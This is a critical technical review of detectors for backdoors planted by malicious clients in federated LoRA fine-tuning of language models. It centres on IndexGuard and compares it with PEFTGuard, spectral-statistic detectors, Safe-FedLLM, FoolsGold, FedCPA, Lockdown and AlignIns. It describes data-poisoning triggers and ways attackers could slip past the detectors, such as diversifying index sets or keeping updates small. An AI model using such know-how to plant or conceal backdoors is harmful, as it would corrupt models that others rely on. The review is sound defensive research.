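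Even the repaired condition doesn't explain why the attackers in the published matrix overlap more than the honest clients, with an average of 0.331 against 0.285. Two attackers whose sets both contain T must overlap by at least K_T/K. Of the 36 pairs of attackers, 35 overlap by at least 0.29, but only 31 by at least 0.30, so an imprint of 0.29K could guarantee an average overlap of about 0.28, and one of 0.30K only about 0.26. Both are below the honest average.

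The theorem's requirement is probably too strict because it counts only the imprint and leaves out the ordinary task, which attackers also learn. If attackers share a fraction k of their lists through the trigger and overlap on the rest as honest clients do, then k + (1 − k) × 0.285 = 0.331. This gives k = 0.064, or about 15,000 coordinates, which is much more plausible than 65,000. But this simple model also predicts an overlap of 0.267 between attackers and honest clients, and the observed overlap is 0.238, so poisoning must change the lists in other ways too.

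### From a cohesion gap to a verdict

A gap between two averages does not guarantee that the server will cluster clients correctly, because clustering depends on the individual overlaps and a single unusual client can still cause an error. The theorem also sets no minimum for the overlap between honest clients, so they could split into several clusters.

The removal rule is also stricter than the theorem. With two clusters, it requires a cohesion gap of 0.10. Without noise, guaranteeing that gap would take a K_T/K of at least 0.385, or 88,000 coordinates.

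The theorems also do not bound the probability of a false alarm, in which the server removes a cluster in a round without attackers.

More fundamentally, the proof does not require T to come from a backdoor. Six hospitals that use the same record template could share a set of coordinates that other hospitals rarely select. They would satisfy the theorem's assumptions as well as six attackers do, and the theorem would correctly predict that they are more cohesive. Overlap alone therefore cannot show whether a group is malicious.

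Attackers can also make changes too small to detect. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue this generally in *Hammer and Anvil*, using the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detectors work when this distance is large, but any detector that lets the model learn must accept some updates, so a backdoor whose update deviates little enough will also pass. They therefore combine detection with fine-tuning on trusted data, which is best at removing weak backdoors. Their distance depends on the values of the updates, so the argument does not transfer exactly to index sets. However, the separation theorem has the same weakness, because its inequality fails when K_T is small. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover attackers who deliberately diversify their index sets.

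### Rotated LoRA factors

The theorems treat coordinates as fixed, but LoRA's coordinates are partly arbitrary, because BR and R⁻¹A give the same model as B and A. Suppose gradient descent changes one cell in a row of B by 1 and its neighbour by 0. If the server had broadcast the same model with these two components rotated by 45 degrees, both cells would have changed by about 0.71. If s(K) is 0.8, one of the two cells is on the list in the first case and neither is in the second, though the resulting model is the same.

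An experiment in *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging depends on clients sharing a common set of coordinates. Clients applied random rotations to their factors before the server averaged them. This left each client's own adapted model unchanged, but the shared model's accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers, was only 31.8%, about the level of guessing. When clients instead rotated their factors to match the previous global adapter, accuracy reached 87.6% in the main three-client test.

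The broadcast adapter gives index sets this common reference at the start of a round, but local training then moves clients away from it. Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Align Before Aggregation*, with eight clients fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. Their score compares the row space of a client's A matrix with that of the server's reference, and equals 1 when the two coincide. The median was well below 1 even when all clients used the same rank. Because the score ignores rotations within the space, the low median reflects a real difference in what A represents rather than a relabelling. This doesn't invalidate the comparison of index sets, but the shared starting point can't keep clients' factors aligned throughout a round.

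Coordinates can also change between rounds. Servers that average the products BA usually split the result into factors by singular value decomposition. Qiao and colleagues point out that this can flip the signs of components or swap two components of nearly equal strength. A sign flip doesn't affect absolute changes, but a swap changes the indices of all the cells involved. IndexGuard compares clients only within a round, when they all have the same factors, so a swap doesn't affect it. A detector that compared one client's index sets across rounds could treat the swap as a change in behaviour.

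The optimiser determines how much the starting factors matter. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) prove in *LoRA Done RITE* that gradient descent and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, can both change the model differently depending on how the same product is split into factors. If one factor is doubled and the other halved, gradient descent makes changes half as large in the first and twice as large in the second, so the index set shifts towards the second. A simplified Adam makes changes of the same size in both versions, so this scaling doesn't affect its index sets, but they still depend on how the factors are rotated.

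Yen and colleagues also observe that most of the change often occurs in one factor. In their plot, the norm of B (its overall size) changes considerably while that of A barely changes. If the largest changes were all in B, the coordinates that clients change most would overlap more by chance. The plot doesn't show whether they are, because A starts with random values and its norm can stay steady while many individual entries change.

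### What a large change means under Adam

Dogani and colleagues train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0002 for the Llama models. Adam keeps a running average m of each coordinate's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the coordinate by about

−(learning rate) × m/√v

*Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimiser, notes that the learning rate approximately limits the size of each step and interprets m/√v as a signal-to-noise ratio. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) expresses this as a damping factor of (1 + η²)^(−1/2), where η is the standard deviation of a coordinate's gradient divided by its mean. The factor is 1 when the gradient never varies and about 0.2 when η is 5. More recent analyses, such as *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) and *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), interpret the step size in much the same way.

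Under Adam, a coordinate can rank among the most changed because its gradient is consistent, even if the gradient is small. For example, over 100 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002, one coordinate might have a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while another has a gradient of +1 at 60 of the steps and −1 at the other 40, in mixed order. Gradient descent would move the second coordinate 200 times as far as the first. Adam moves the first by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.004, which reverses their order. The rescaling result doesn't cover this case, because it allows only small differences between the factors that multiply each change.

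Because Adam limits the total change at any coordinate, it also tends to keep κ small, which strengthens the guarantee about shared change. But if many coordinates move steadily in one direction, their totals cluster near the limit. The gaps between them become even narrower, so small errors determine which coordinates are on the list.

A preference for consistent gradients probably helps the detector find backdoors. The Llama clients process 64 examples per step, so if an attacker poisons 5% of its examples, about 96% of its steps include at least one triggered example. The triggered examples all push the model towards the same answer, so coordinates that serve the trigger could accumulate large changes even though the trigger is rare in the data. This makes a shared imprint plausible. But an honest client whose news items are almost all about sport will also push the model steadily towards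 one answer, and two such clients may change many of the same coordinates.

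## Detection experiments with language-model adapters

The theorems don't establish how often the detector works on real adapters, so the evidence for that comes from experiments. In simulated federations, Dogani and colleagues classified nearly all clients correctly, even with skewed data and up to 100 clients. Their results support the basic idea, but inconsistencies between their tables and the lack of attack-free runs make the true error rates uncertain.

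### The simulated federations

By default, six of the 30 clients are attackers who share a trigger. Each attacker poisons 5% of its own examples. The attackers do nothing to avoid detection and report their index sets honestly. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 sets the skew of the data.

The experiments cover five models. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are small models that read a text and output a class. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B generate text, so they classify by writing out the label. All clients train adapters of rank 8.

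Besides standard LoRA, Dogani and colleagues tested four variants. QLoRA stores the frozen model in 4 bits per parameter to save memory. AdaLoRA assigns a higher rank to the layers that need it most. LoRA+ trains B at a higher learning rate than A, and DoRA adjusts the direction of a weight matrix separately from its magnitude.

### Accuracy by trigger and by model

Each cell below gives the share of clients that the server classified correctly, followed by the AUC.

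| Trigger | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 100% / 1.000 | 100% / 1.000 |
| Rare word | 98.2% / 0.996 | 99.6% / 0.996 |
| Sentence structure | 99.3% / 0.998 | 100% / 1.000 |
| Writing style | 100% / 1.000 | 99.3% / 0.982 |

On the two instruction datasets, both measures were perfect.

The lowest accuracy is 98.2%, for the rare word on AG News. With 30 clients, the server misclassified an average of 0.54 clients per round. If all of these errors were missed attackers, it missed 9% of the attackers, and if all were false alarms, it excluded 2.25% of the honest clients. Dogani and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately, although a missed attacker can poison the model while a false alarm only reduces its training data.

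The lowest AUC is 0.982, for the writing-style trigger on SST-2. At that AUC, on average, two or three of the 144 pairs of one attacker and one honest client are ranked in the wrong order.

The choice of model made little difference to detection accuracy. With the inserted sentence as the trigger, accuracy was at least 99.7% for the Llama models, 99.0% for BERT and 98.3% for RoBERTa. Accuracy was at least 99.3% for all five kinds of adapter.

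LoRA+ is a useful test because it trains B faster, which should concentrate the largest changes there and increase the overlap between all clients. That could make attackers harder to distinguish, but accuracy was still at least 99.8%. However, these comparisons between models and adapters used only the inserted sentence, which is one of the easiest triggers to detect, so the choice of model and adapter may matter more with harder triggers.

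### Skewed data, light poisoning and large federations

Dogani and colleagues also varied one condition at a time on AG News. The table shows how detection accuracy (%) changed from the easiest setting to the hardest.

| Condition | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 | 99.1 → 97.2 | 99.6 → 98.7 | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 99.3 |
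| Poisoned share of an attacker's data from 20% to 5% | 99.8 → 98.1 | 100 → 99.0 | 100 → 99.3 | 100 → 99.6 |
| Attackers among 40 clients from 8 to 2 | 98.2 → 97.6 | 99.3 → 98.9 | 100 → 99.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Clients from 25 to 100, a fifth of them attackers | 98.2 → 95.4 | 99.3 → 97.5 | 100 → 98.2 | 100 → 98.6 |

Stronger skew roughly triples the number of mistakes for the rare word, from 0.27 to 0.84 clients per round. That is still a good result, because skew this extreme could lead the server to confuse groups of honest clients with the attackers. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, about 97% of clients would take more than half of their news items from one of the four topics. The 24 honest clients would then fall into groups of around six with similar data, each about as large as the group of attackers.

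If the figures hold up, this is some of the best evidence for the method. It is also surprising, because the server looks for only two clusters. It has to group honest clients from all four topics together and separate them from the attackers, whose ordinary data are just as skewed. An overlap matrix for this setting would show how the attackers stand out. Dogani and colleagues printed one matrix but don't give its Dirichlet parameter, so readers can't tell whether it applies here.

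Heavier poisoning makes attackers easier to detect, probably because the trigger then accounts for more of each attacker's update. No experiment uses a poisoning rate below 5%, so it is unclear how well the detector finds attackers who poison less.

Accuracy is misleading when there are few attackers. With two attackers among 40 clients, a detector that flags nobody is right 95% of the time. The reported 97.6% accuracy for the rare word means about one mistake per round, so the server could be missing almost half of the attackers. The AUC of 0.993 suggests that attackers usually ranked near the top, but it doesn't show that the server excluded them.

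In the largest federation, of 100 clients, the server misclassifies 4.6 clients per round for the rare word. If all of them were attackers, it would be missing 23% of the 20 attackers. Dogani and colleagues divided the same dataset among more clients, so each client had a quarter as much data in the federation of 100 as in the one of 25. Smaller local datasets make updates noisier, which alone could explain the decline. The number of clients might therefore matter less than the amount of data each one has. Federations of phones can have far more than 100 clients, and no experiment tested one that large.

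### Training with the filter switched on

To test whether detection keeps the backdoor out of the shared model, Dogani and colleagues trained BERT-base on SST-2 and Llama-2-7B on AG News for about 30 rounds under attack, once with the filter and once without it. Without the filter, the attack success rate quickly reached 1.0 for both models. With it, the rate stayed low and fluctuated slightly. They plot the rate but don't give a final value.

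The filter also lowered clean accuracy, from 0.921 to 0.895 on SST-2 and from 0.690 to 0.651 on AG News. On SST-2, this means about a third more mistakes on ordinary reviews. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the application, but a backdoor that works almost every time would usually be much worse.

Dogani and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the removal of the attackers and their data. If an attacker poisons 5% of its examples, excluding it also deprives the model of the other 95%. But mistakenly excluding honest clients would also lower accuracy, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. A third run with only the honest clients would separate them, because any further loss of accuracy in the filtered run, compared with this one, would come from the detector's mistakes.

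An accuracy of 0.690 is also low for AG News, where fine-tuned models usually score above 0.90. Excluding clients could reduce accuracy by a different amount in a model that has learned the task properly.

Average accuracy can also hide harm to a few clients. If all the mistakes were false alarms, 0.54 mistakes per round could mean that the server occasionally excludes each honest client, or that it excludes the same one in more than half of the rounds. Clients with unusual data are most at risk. If the server repeatedly excludes the only hospital that treats a certain disease, the model might learn little about that disease while its overall accuracy barely changes.

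### Problems with the reported figures

Computing the AUC requires a score for each client, but in the method as described, the server only decides whether to remove or keep a whole cluster. Dogani and colleagues write that they vary a threshold on a "suspiciousness score", but they don't define the score.

For the sentence-structure trigger on IMDB, a set of film reviews, the reported AUC is 1.000 but the reported accuracy is 98.9%. If the score used to compute the AUC were just the server's verdict to exclude or keep each client, every wrong verdict would lower the AUC. The AUC therefore measures a ranking that the server doesn't use to decide whom to exclude, and readers can't recompute it from the paper. The description of the datasets also omits IMDB.

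For AG News, the accuracy and AUC for all four triggers, including the standard deviations, are identical in federations of 20 clients with six attackers, 25 with five, and 30 with six. For example, accuracy for the rare-word trigger is 98.20% ± 0.31 in all three. The rounded figures for 40 clients with eight attackers also match.

Separate experiments would almost never agree this closely. The results for 50 clients do differ, with an accuracy of 97.0% for the rare word. Someone may have reused the numbers from one experiment in several tables, or mislabelled a table. Either way, the tables cover fewer independent experiments than they appear to, and the accuracy for 25 clients, where the trend up to 100 clients starts, is uncertain.

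Other results differ between two tables that both cover federations of 40 clients, apparently with the same 5% poisoning. For the writing-style trigger, accuracy is 99.6% in one table and 100% for every number of attackers in the other. This difference is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs, which makes the exact agreement between federations of different sizes even harder to explain.

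Dogani and colleagues don't state how many runs or rounds they averaged. In a single round with 30 clients, accuracy can't fall between 96.7% and 100%, so a figure such as 98.2% must combine several rounds. They also don't name the model used for the main results, in which detection of the inserted sentence is perfect on both AG News and SST-2. In the separate comparison of the five models, no model has perfect detection on both datasets.

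The main gap is that no experiment measures false alarms in a federation without attackers, although many real federations may never face an attack. The stated removal rule is too strict to catch even the attackers in the published overlap matrix, so it may cause few false alarms, but the experiments may have used a looser rule. Running the same code without attackers would show how often the server excludes honest clients.

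Dogani and colleagues compare their accuracy only with that of centralised detectors. They could have run defences that read clients' updates, such as AlignIns, on the same federations with secure aggregation switched off. *FedGraph*, which also defends federated LoRA training against triggers, is another natural comparison. Without such tests, it is unclear how much accuracy the server loses by seeing only positions.

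The conference page for the paper by Dogani and colleagues shows no correction. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication, independent check of the code or real deployment. This is not unusual for a paper published in 2026, but it means all the direct evidence for IndexGuard comes from its developers.

### Detectors that read adapter values

A detector with access to an adapter's values has more information than one with access only to coordinate positions. Three such detectors achieve high accuracy, but all need labelled examples of malicious training.

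*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different risk, that someone downloads a backdoored adapter from a public platform such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. The person checking a download has its weights but doesn't know the training data or the trigger.

They built a benchmark of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. It covers several models and the same four kinds of textual trigger and five kinds of adapter as IndexGuard's experiments. They then trained a classifier on labelled adapters to distinguish the two classes using only the adapters' weights, without running the language model. The classifier was 99% accurate on classification tasks and 100% on text generation, with an AUC of 1.0 for both.

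Sun and colleagues also report that the classifier works on types of attack, adapter types and ranks that were absent from its training data. This makes it more likely that the classifier learned a general pattern that backdoors leave in the weights and didn't just memorise particular triggers. But the classifier still depends on a large labelled collection, which someone has to extend as models change.

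**Spectral statistics.** Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They first compute the singular values of the product BA, which is the adapter's change to a weight matrix. These values measure how strongly the change acts in each of several independent directions. A backdoor links one cue to one answer, so a single strong direction might be enough to produce it. For example, the largest singular value accounts for 75% of the total when the values are 6, 1 and 1, but only 37.5% when they are 3, 3 and 2.

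The detector uses this share and four other statistics:

- the largest singular value itself
- the overall size of the change
- the entropy of the singular values, which is higher when they are more equal
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest

It computes all five for the query, key, value and output matrices of one late layer. They depend only on the product BA, so rotating the factors does not change them, though it can change an index set.

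For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted score, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. They then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it classified all of them correctly in every family. The poisoned adapters included some whose training data was only 1% poisoned.

These tests are small. Even with no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6% at 95% confidence, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms on a platform with 10,000 benign adapters.

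The test also used the same two triggers as the training data, the rare word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so it doesn't show that the detector recognises new triggers. The benchmark's description names the datasets used to train the benign adapters but not those used for the poisoned ones. If the two groups were trained on different datasets, the detector may partly be recognising the datasets.

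The results suggest which layers and matrices might be useful for index-set detectors. Benign and poisoned adapters were much easier to tell apart when placed in layer 21 (0.79 on a combined measure from 0 to 1) than in layer 9 (0.07). For Llama, the classifier relied mainly on the query, output and key matrices.

IndexGuard monitors the query and value matrices in every layer, so it may include many coordinates that help little in detecting the backdoor and leave out some useful ones. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because a matrix can have distinctive singular values even if attackers don't share many of its most-changed positions. Testing IndexGuard on different layers and matrices would show whether it is monitoring the wrong coordinates.

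*Safe-FedLLM* describes a detector that works inside a federation, as IndexGuard does, but uses the values of each update. The server takes the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, rescales them to a total length of one and applies a logistic regression. Training the detector requires updates from simulated federated training, labeled as benign or malicious.

The main tests had ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server sampled three clients per round for 100 rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B and three malicious clients, the variant that gives one verdict per client found every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of honest ones, depending on the datasets. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 60 verdicts, three in each of the first 20 rounds. A rate of 7.5% would then be three false alarms among 40 honest updates.

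The probe becomes less precise in later rounds because the shared adapter changes and the updates no longer resemble the ones the probe was trained on. To avoid this, each client in another variant trains a second "shadow" adapter, which starts from fixed values and is used only for detection. This variant made no mistakes with three malicious clients, but it doubled memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

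The shadow variant also protected the shared model. On one pair of datasets, the model trained without attackers avoided rule-breaking answers to 90.8% of harmful requests, as measured by pattern matching. With three malicious clients, the rate fell to 51.7%. The shadow variant raised it to 91.9%, compared with 60.2% for Multi-Krum, an older defence that favours updates close to many others.

However, these clients trained on harmful conversations rather than planting a trigger. Such training changes the model's ordinary behaviour and may be much easier to detect than a backdoor in 5% of the data. The honest clients used different collections of conversations, so the probe may also have learned to recognise which collection a client used. *Safe-FedLLM* acknowledges that the probe depends on the adapter's initial random values and may transfer poorly to other models.

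### Judging an adapter and judging a client

Dogani and colleagues compare their results with PEFTGuard's and conclude that IndexGuard performs about as well. But the average scores they give for PEFTGuard are exactly the headline figures that Sun and colleagues published, so Dogani and colleagues probably copied them and didn't run PEFTGuard on their own federations.

| Detector | What it reads | Labels needed | Test | Result |
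|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Attention weights of an adapter | Benign and backdoored adapters | Finished adapters | 99–100% accuracy |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 20 statistics from one layer | 500 adapters per model family | 100 finished adapters per family | 100% accuracy |
| *Safe-FedLLM* | First-layer changes to B | Simulated client updates | Federation of 10 clients, no triggers | All malicious updates found, with 0–7.5% false alarms, at 30% malicious clients |
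| Dogani and colleagues | Positions of the K largest changes | None | Federations of 20 to 100 clients | 95.4–100% accuracy |

Accuracies from these tests are not directly comparable. Labelling every adapter benign is 50% accurate on the spectral test, where half of the adapters are poisoned, but 80% accurate in IndexGuard's default federation.

The tasks also differ, because a classifier of finished adapters has to decide whether an adapter contains a backdoor, while a federated server has to identify which clients are inserting one. Once a backdoor enters the shared adapter, every client receives it at the start of the next round. An honest client's adapter may still contain the backdoor after local training, in which case even a perfect classifier would flag that client. To identify the attackers, the server has to examine what each client changed during the round. A classifier trained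 on finished adapters may judge these changes poorly, because a single round's update can look very different from a complete adapter.

IndexGuard compares clients with one another, so it can't check a single downloaded adapter. Overlap alone also can't distinguish a shared backdoor from an unusual pattern that several honest clients share. A supervised detector could in principle learn to do so if its training data included groups of such clients.

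A federated server has to decide which clients to exclude every round, so small error rates add up. If it wrongly excluded 2.25% of honest clients per round, independently each time, about half of them would lose at least one round of training over 30 rounds. If it missed each attacker 9% of the time, an attacker would have a 94% chance of getting at least one poisoned update into the model over the same period. One poisoned update might have little lasting effect, because honest clients keep training the model afterwards, but detection scores alone can't show how many it takes to plant a backdoor.

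## Earlier experiments on whole-model updates

Before IndexGuard, researchers had tried several ways of finding attackers by comparing what clients change. They mostly trained image classifiers, and clients sent updates to the whole model to the server, which could read every value.

These methods make different assumptions about how similar honest clients are. In FedCPA (2023), the server treats a client as suspicious if it differs too much from the others, whereas in FoolsGold (2020), as in IndexGuard, the server suspects clients that are too similar to each other. Dogani and colleagues include neither FedCPA nor FoolsGold in their table of earlier defences.

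### FoolsGold and suspicious similarity

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold on the assumption that attackers with a common goal send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary more. The server compares the last layer of every pair of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server then gives little weight in the average to any update that closely resembles another client's.

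Later tests by other researchers gave mostly poor results. In *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, Han, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated 20 clients with non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Four clients were attackers whose trigger was a small patch of noise. FoolsGold lowered the attack success rate from 71.0% to 54.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 72.1% to 45.5%, probably because the server gave little weight to many honest clients too.

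Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested FoolsGold on IID data in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. It did not reduce accuracy when there were no attackers. It cut the success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% for Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. It did not help against BadNet, in which attackers train on images with the same patch and which succeeded 67.6% of the time without the defence and 68.8% with it.

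BadNet's attackers may not have stood out, even though they share a trigger, because honest clients also send similar updates when data are IID. Neurotoxin's attackers all use the same neglected parameters, which probably makes their updates far more alike than those of honest clients. High similarity is therefore informative only when compared with the similarity between honest clients, as in IndexGuard's cohesion rule.

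### FedCPA and the most and least important parameters

Han and colleagues took the opposite approach in their own method, FedCPA. They rank parameters by an importance score, which for client i and parameter m is

importanceᵢ[m] = |Δᵢ[m] × θᵢ[m]|

Here θᵢ[m] is the parameter's value after local training. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.02 and ends at 0.50, while another changes by 0.05 and ends at 0.01. FedCPA gives the first a score of 0.0100 and the second 0.0005, whereas IndexGuard would rank the second higher because it changed more.

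For each client, the server lists the most important 1% of parameters and the least important 1%. It compares these lists between clients by Jaccard similarity J, the number of shared positions divided by the number of positions that appear in at least one of the two lists. In the earlier toy example, clients 3 and 4 share two of their four positions, so their overlap is 0.50 but their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The server also calculates a rank correlation ρ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which measures whether two clients put their shared parameters in the same order. It then adds the four results:

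similarity(i, j) = J(top lists) + J(bottom lists) + ρ(top) + ρ(bottom)

A client's normality score is its average similarity to the clients in that round plus its similarity to the previous global model. The server rescales these scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and turns each rescaled score s into a weight:

weight = ln(s / (1 − s)) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

A client with s below about 0.38 gets no weight, and one above about 0.62 gets full weight. Because the lowest scorer always has s = 0, the server discards at least one client's update every round, even if every client is honest. In the main tests, which used ten clients per round, that is at least a tenth of the updates.

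Han and colleagues ranked the parameters of a global model by importance, let honest clients train it, and ranked the parameters again. Parameters in the middle of the ranking moved more than those at the top and bottom. The researchers then trained two copies of the same global model, one honestly and one maliciously. Malicious training disturbed the top and bottom of the ranking more than honest training did. Han and colleagues suggest that attackers alter the most important parameters and also draw on ones the model had barely used. The pattern held on three datasets and at several levels of data skew.

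This experiment compares each client with the global model, not with other clients. If every honest client keeps most of the global model's top parameters, honest clients must also share many of them with each other, but Han and colleagues don't report those overlaps.

Some of the similarity also comes from the formula. All clients start the round with the same parameter values, and local training usually changes them only slightly, so the factor θ is nearly the same for every client. Even two clients with completely different data would tend to give a low score to a parameter close to zero. IndexGuard ranks coordinates by change alone, so its index sets don't have this built-in similarity.

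The next table gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy in percent, first without a defence and then with FedCPA. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 71.0 → 21.9 | 72.1 → 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 50.9 → 12.5 | 69.3 → 72.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5 | 96.6 → 43.2 | 39.5 → 30.1 |
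| TinyImageNet | 0.8 | 96.1 → 4.8 | 38.8 → 38.7 |

FedCPA had the lowest attack success rate of any defence in each of these tests. But the 43.2% on TinyImageNet is an average over the last ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points, so the backdoor must have worked nearly every time in some rounds and hardly ever in others. On a third dataset, of house numbers, the attack succeeded only 22.2% of the time without any defence and 20.6% with FedCPA, so that test is weak evidence of how well FedCPA works.

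These attackers also poisoned far more of their data than the 5% in IndexGuard's default tests, so FedCPA's results don't show that it could detect such light poisoning.

Han and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 18.9% without the top lists and to 36.8% without the bottom lists, so the least important parameters were more useful for detecting attackers than the most important ones. IndexGuard has no equivalent of the bottom lists. When the server compared each client only with the previous global model, the attack success rate was 20.2%. Much of the protection therefore doesn't depend on comparing clients with each other.

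The method is sensitive to list length. The attack success rate was 12.5% with lists of 1% of the parameters and 15.6% with 2%. With 0.5% it was 63.4%, worse than the 50.9% without a defence, and with 5% it was 51.6%. Han and colleagues explain that short lists contain too little evidence, while long ones also pick up ordinary differences between clients' data. IndexGuard ranks coordinates by another measure, so its best length may be quite different, but this result is a good reason to test several values of K.

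### Lockdown and votes on parameters

A server can also use positions to choose which parameters to keep, without judging whether any client is malicious. In *Lockdown* (NeurIPS 2023), Huang, Hu and colleagues first tried to clean a finished model by pruning, which means setting suspicious parameters to zero. Against a federated backdoor, pruning reduced the attack success rate to around 30% only when it removed so many parameters that clean accuracy fell by about 35%. The backdoor parameters were statistically similar to the others, so the pruning method couldn't identify them.

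Lockdown tries to keep the two kinds of parameters apart during training. Each client has a mask, which is a list of the parameters that it may train. All clients start with the same random mask and then adapt it to their own data:

1. The client trains only the parameters in its mask.
2. In each layer, it drops the parameters with the smallest absolute values from the mask.
3. At the start of the next round, it adds as many new ones, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data.

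Honest clients' masks should suit the ordinary task, and only attackers' masks should keep parameters that serve the trigger. After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each parameter and sets to zero any parameter whose count is below a threshold.

Suppose five clients share a model with eight parameters, and the threshold is three votes. Clients 1 and 2 are attackers, and their trigger relies on parameters 6 and 7.

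| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacker) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2 (attacker) | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 5 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Votes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The server keeps parameters 1, 2, 3 and 5 and removes the backdoor. It also removes parameter 4, which two honest clients use, perhaps for a topic that is rare in the other clients' data. With a threshold of two, the server would keep both parameter 4 and the backdoor.

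Lockdown therefore never excludes an honest client, but it can remove what the model learned from a minority of honest clients. The server also takes the vote only at the end of training, so the backdoor can remain in the shared model until then.

The server needs only the number of votes for each parameter and the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation could in principle provide both without revealing any client's mask. IndexGuard lacks this advantage because its server compares clients in pairs.

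On non-IID data, Huang and colleagues report that Lockdown reduced the attack success rate by 83% and clean accuracy by 2.7%. Krum, the older defence that Multi-Krum extends, reduced attack success by 86.1% but also lowered accuracy by 43.6%. Lockdown also reduces communication, because clients exchange only the parameters in their masks.

Xu and colleagues tested Lockdown independently, with 20 clients and IID data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 61.7% to 6.9%. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 97.5% to 27.4%, but individual results ranged from 0.7% to 55.2%. None of these attackers tried to manipulate the vote.

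Lockdown failed in a larger federation of 100 clients, where the server picked 20 per round. BadNet succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on both IID and non-IID data, possibly because each client took part in only about one round in five, so its mask had fewer chances to diverge from the common starting mask. If so, Lockdown would be a poor fit for large federations of phones, where most clients participate rarely.

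### AlignIns and the direction of changes

With AlignIns, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, the server uses information that index sets leave out, namely the direction of each change.

For each coordinate, the server finds the majority sign, which is positive if more clients increased the coordinate than decreased it. A client's sign alignment is the share of its 30% most-changed coordinates where its sign matches the majority. In the toy example, client 1 increased coordinates 3 and 19 and decreased 8 and 33. If most clients increased 3, 8 and 19 and decreased 33, client 1 matches the majority on three of its four coordinates, so its sign alignment is 0.75.

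The server also calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update and the current global model. Xu and colleagues expect the backdoor task to make attackers' updates point in a different direction from honest ones.

For each check, the server then measures how many standard deviations each client's score is from the median. By default, it excludes any client more than one standard deviation above or below it. Suppose the sign alignments of five clients are 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.90. The median is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The last client is 2.4 standard deviations above the median, so the server excludes it, even though it agrees with the majority most closely.

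Finally, the server applies clipping, which means that it scales down any remaining update that is longer than the median.

This filter is strict. If honest clients' scores were normally distributed, each check would exclude about a third of them, and two independent checks would together exclude more than half. Without attackers, accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.5% to 88.6%. But clients with IID data have similar examples, so excluding this many could do more harm when the data is skewed.

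Xu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the server's average can be from the average of the honest updates. The proof requires that attackers make up less than a third of the clients and that the filter keep at least n − 2m clients, where n is the total number of clients and m is the number of attackers. With 20 clients and four attackers, the filter has to keep at least 12, and the default filter may not always do so. The result limits only the size of the error, and a small error can still contain a backdoor.

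In experiments on IID CIFAR-10, AlignIns reduced the average attack success rate to 2.2%, close to the 2.1% for a hypothetical perfect filter that knows which clients are attackers. In the 100-client federation where Lockdown and FoolsGold failed, the rate with AlignIns was 0.9% on IID data and 1.9% on non-IID data.

However, the checks alone do not explain this success. The table shows BadNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 with different parts of the method.

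| Parts used | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Direction relative to the global model only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both checks | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both checks and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With non-IID data, the two checks still let the attack succeed almost half the time. Clipping seems to have provided the protection that the checks lacked, probably by limiting the influence of attackers they missed. IndexGuard's server can't clip updates because it never sees them, so IndexGuard has no such safeguard against the attackers it misses.

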